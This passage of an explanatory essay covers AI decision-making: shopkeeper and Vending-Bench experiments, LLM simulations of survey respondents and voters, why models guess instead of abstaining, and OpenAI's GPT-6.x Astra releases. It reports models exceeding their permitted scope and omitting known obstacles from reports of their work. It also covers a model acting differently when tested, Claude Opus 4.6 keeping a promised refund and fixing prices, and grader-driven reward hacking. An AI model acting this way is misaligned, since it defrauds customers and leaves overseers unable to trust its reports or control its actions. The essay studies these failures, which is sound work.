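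In the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer Claude models and gave them better tools for tracking stock and researching suppliers. It also made the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting for an order. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic thought the required checks had helped a good deal. As in the baker's case, looking up the information takes a minute and often changes the price. Because the models, tools and rules all changed together, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

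Some of the earlier problems remained. Claude was ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, until someone pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. Anthropic traced much of the trouble to training that makes models eager to please, a trait that is useful in an assistant but loses money when the model runs a shop.

### One voter for a nation

Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 an easier version of Multivac's task in "Franchise". They wrote first-person descriptions of thousands of respondents to American election surveys, using traits such as age, race, party and church attendance, and had the model complete a sentence about how each person voted.

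GPT-3's predictions of how people voted matched their own answers 85 to 89% of the time in three presidential elections, including the 2020 election, which took place after its training text ended. However, a person's party largely predicts their vote, and the model did poorly on people with no party leaning. Overall, it predicted that about 47% of the 2020 respondents had voted for Donald Trump, but only 41% said they had. With a six-point error, it would predict the wrong winner in many elections.

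Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) used interviews instead of short profiles. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours, and a language model that had read the transcript then answered survey questions as that person. Its answers matched the real person's about 69% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time two weeks later, so the model's accuracy was 85% of theirs. For a model given only basic facts such as age and sex, that ratio was 71%. A two-hour interview therefore reveals a good deal about the person interviewed, but Multivac needed its interview to reveal something about everyone else.

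Later studies are less encouraging. Olivier Toubia, Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to hundreds of questions and tested them in 19 new studies. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they were based on, and varied less from one twin to another than real people's answers do. A model can be accurate without capturing how people differ. If 80% of people would say yes to a question, a model that predicts yes for everybody is right 80% of the time but never identifies who would say no.

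SimBench, by Tiancheng Hu and colleagues (2025), tests how well models predict the spread of answers across a group of people. A model scores 0 for doing no better than assuming every answer is equally common, and 100 for a perfect match. The best model scored about 41. Larger models did better, but longer thinking did not help. The training that turns a pretrained network into an assistant improved predictions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided.

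When Ang Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to simulate American elections, they found that the results moved further towards the Democrats as the model made up more of each voter's biography. Jessica Hullman and colleagues (2026) argued that researchers can't justify such simulations just by showing that they look realistic, and should use answers from real people to correct them.

That correction also shows how much a few real voters can be worth. A researcher interviews n people, simulates those same people and a great many others, and uses the differences among the n to adjust the simulated total. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of r, the n interviews are worth at most

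n / (1 − r²)

ordinary ones. With r = 0.2, a hundred interviews do the work of 104. With r = 0.8, far better than the digital twins managed, they do the work of 278. Norman Muller would count for fewer than three voters.

### Why models guess

A reasoner with too little evidence can also decline to answer. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explained in 2025 why language models rarely do, and traced part of the cause to pretraining. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, nothing in the text helps the model tell the right date from other plausible ones, and it will get about a fifth or more of the birthdays wrong.

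The other cause is how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model trained to do well on such tests learns to guess.

Kalai and colleagues suggest charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating t in the question. A model that is right with probability p then expects

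p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 a mistake costs one point, with t = 0.75 it costs three, and with t = 0.9 it costs nine.

OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns give their scores per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
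|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

Under the usual rule, the model that guesses at almost everything scores higher than the other model. It scores lower with any penalty above about 0.04 points, and with a penalty of one point, both models would have scored better by leaving the whole test blank.

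Changing the penalty helps only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right. Pretrained networks can do this well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but much less closely after the further training that made it an assistant.

Reasoning training alone does not seem to have fixed this. AbstentionBench, from Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta (2025), includes questions that have no known answer or leave out a fact needed to answer them. Reasoning training made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer such questions, even in mathematics and science, the fields that training had focused on.

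Developers can make models guess less when they try. Artificial Analysis introduced a test in November 2025 that deducts a point for each wrong answer, which is Kalai's rule with t = 0.5. When Gemini 3 Pro failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, the figure was 50%. That is a large improvement, but a model that still gives a wrong answer in half of these cases falls short of a fictional machine like HAL.

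### Doing what was asked

The baker knows what she wants and a vending machine's profit is easy to count, so the goal is clear in both cases. An assistant often has to infer its goal from a short request, and if it infers the wrong one, it chooses badly however well it solves the problem.

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model had not been good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had become less likely to give up when a task got hard. In an interview relayed by Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, Saachi Jain,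 OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A model should stay within its limits without giving up too easily when it meets an obstacle.

Before this, OpenAI's results had alternately worsened and improved. In July OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5. In September it reported that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permitted scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than GPT-6 Astra.

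GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the model as setting new records in professional and scientific work and following users' templates more closely. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they act as intended, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary use may be worse than its scores suggest.

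Reviewers mostly agreed about the model's strengths and weaknesses. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said it had "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at telling what the user wanted. Nobody on a 30-person team at Every, a software and media company, loved the model, and it stopped too soon when coding. Others, especially mathematicians, were delighted. On one set of professional tasks, it scored 37.6% for acting as intended, against 9.3% for the next best model, largely because it asked permission before acting. Sam Altman accepted that OpenAI had more to do to make the models "nice to work with".

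A model can also get information by asking the user before it acts, but this takes the user's time. If a question takes the user one minute and a wrong guess takes five minutes to undo, the model should go ahead whenever it is more than 80% sure of what the user meant. If a wrong guess would destroy ten hours of work, it should ask unless it is more than 99.8% sure. OpenAI gives developers similar advice. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI suggests instructing the model to make reasonable assumptions where they can be reversed, and to check before doing anything that can't be.

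These mistakes can be seen as failures of reasoning. A request is evidence of what someone wants, but it usually states only a small part of it. A person who asks an assistant to make a failing software test pass wants working software, and would be annoyed if the assistant deleted the test. Inferring this from a few words and a lot of background knowledge is abduction. On this view, a model that gets it wrong has reasoned badly about people, even if it reasons well about equations, and better reasoning should help.

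The other view is that the model may understand the request but pursue something else. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that a model can get very good at achieving a goal and "still act in ways that go against what the person intended", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. If the automatic grader in reinforcement learning gives higher scores to reports that sound successful, training will favour leaving out bad news, and a cleverer model will be better at omitting it. Mowshowitz suspects something like this because Astra seems to him very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly.

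Asking the model in a fresh conversation what the user would have wanted can distinguish a fault in its reasoning from a fault in its aims. If it can't answer correctly, its reasoning failed. If it answers correctly but acts differently when given the task, its aims are at fault. The omitted obstacles look more like a fault in aims, because OpenAI describes them as known. Stopping too soon on a piece of software could be either kind of fault.

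A model can also choose badly because of its instructions. The instructions in Vending-Bench are to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,000, but it promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and in a version with rival machines it organised price-fixing. Its reasoning was sound enough and it pursued the aim it was given, but a decent human shopkeeper would have understood that "whatever it takes" didn't include fraud.
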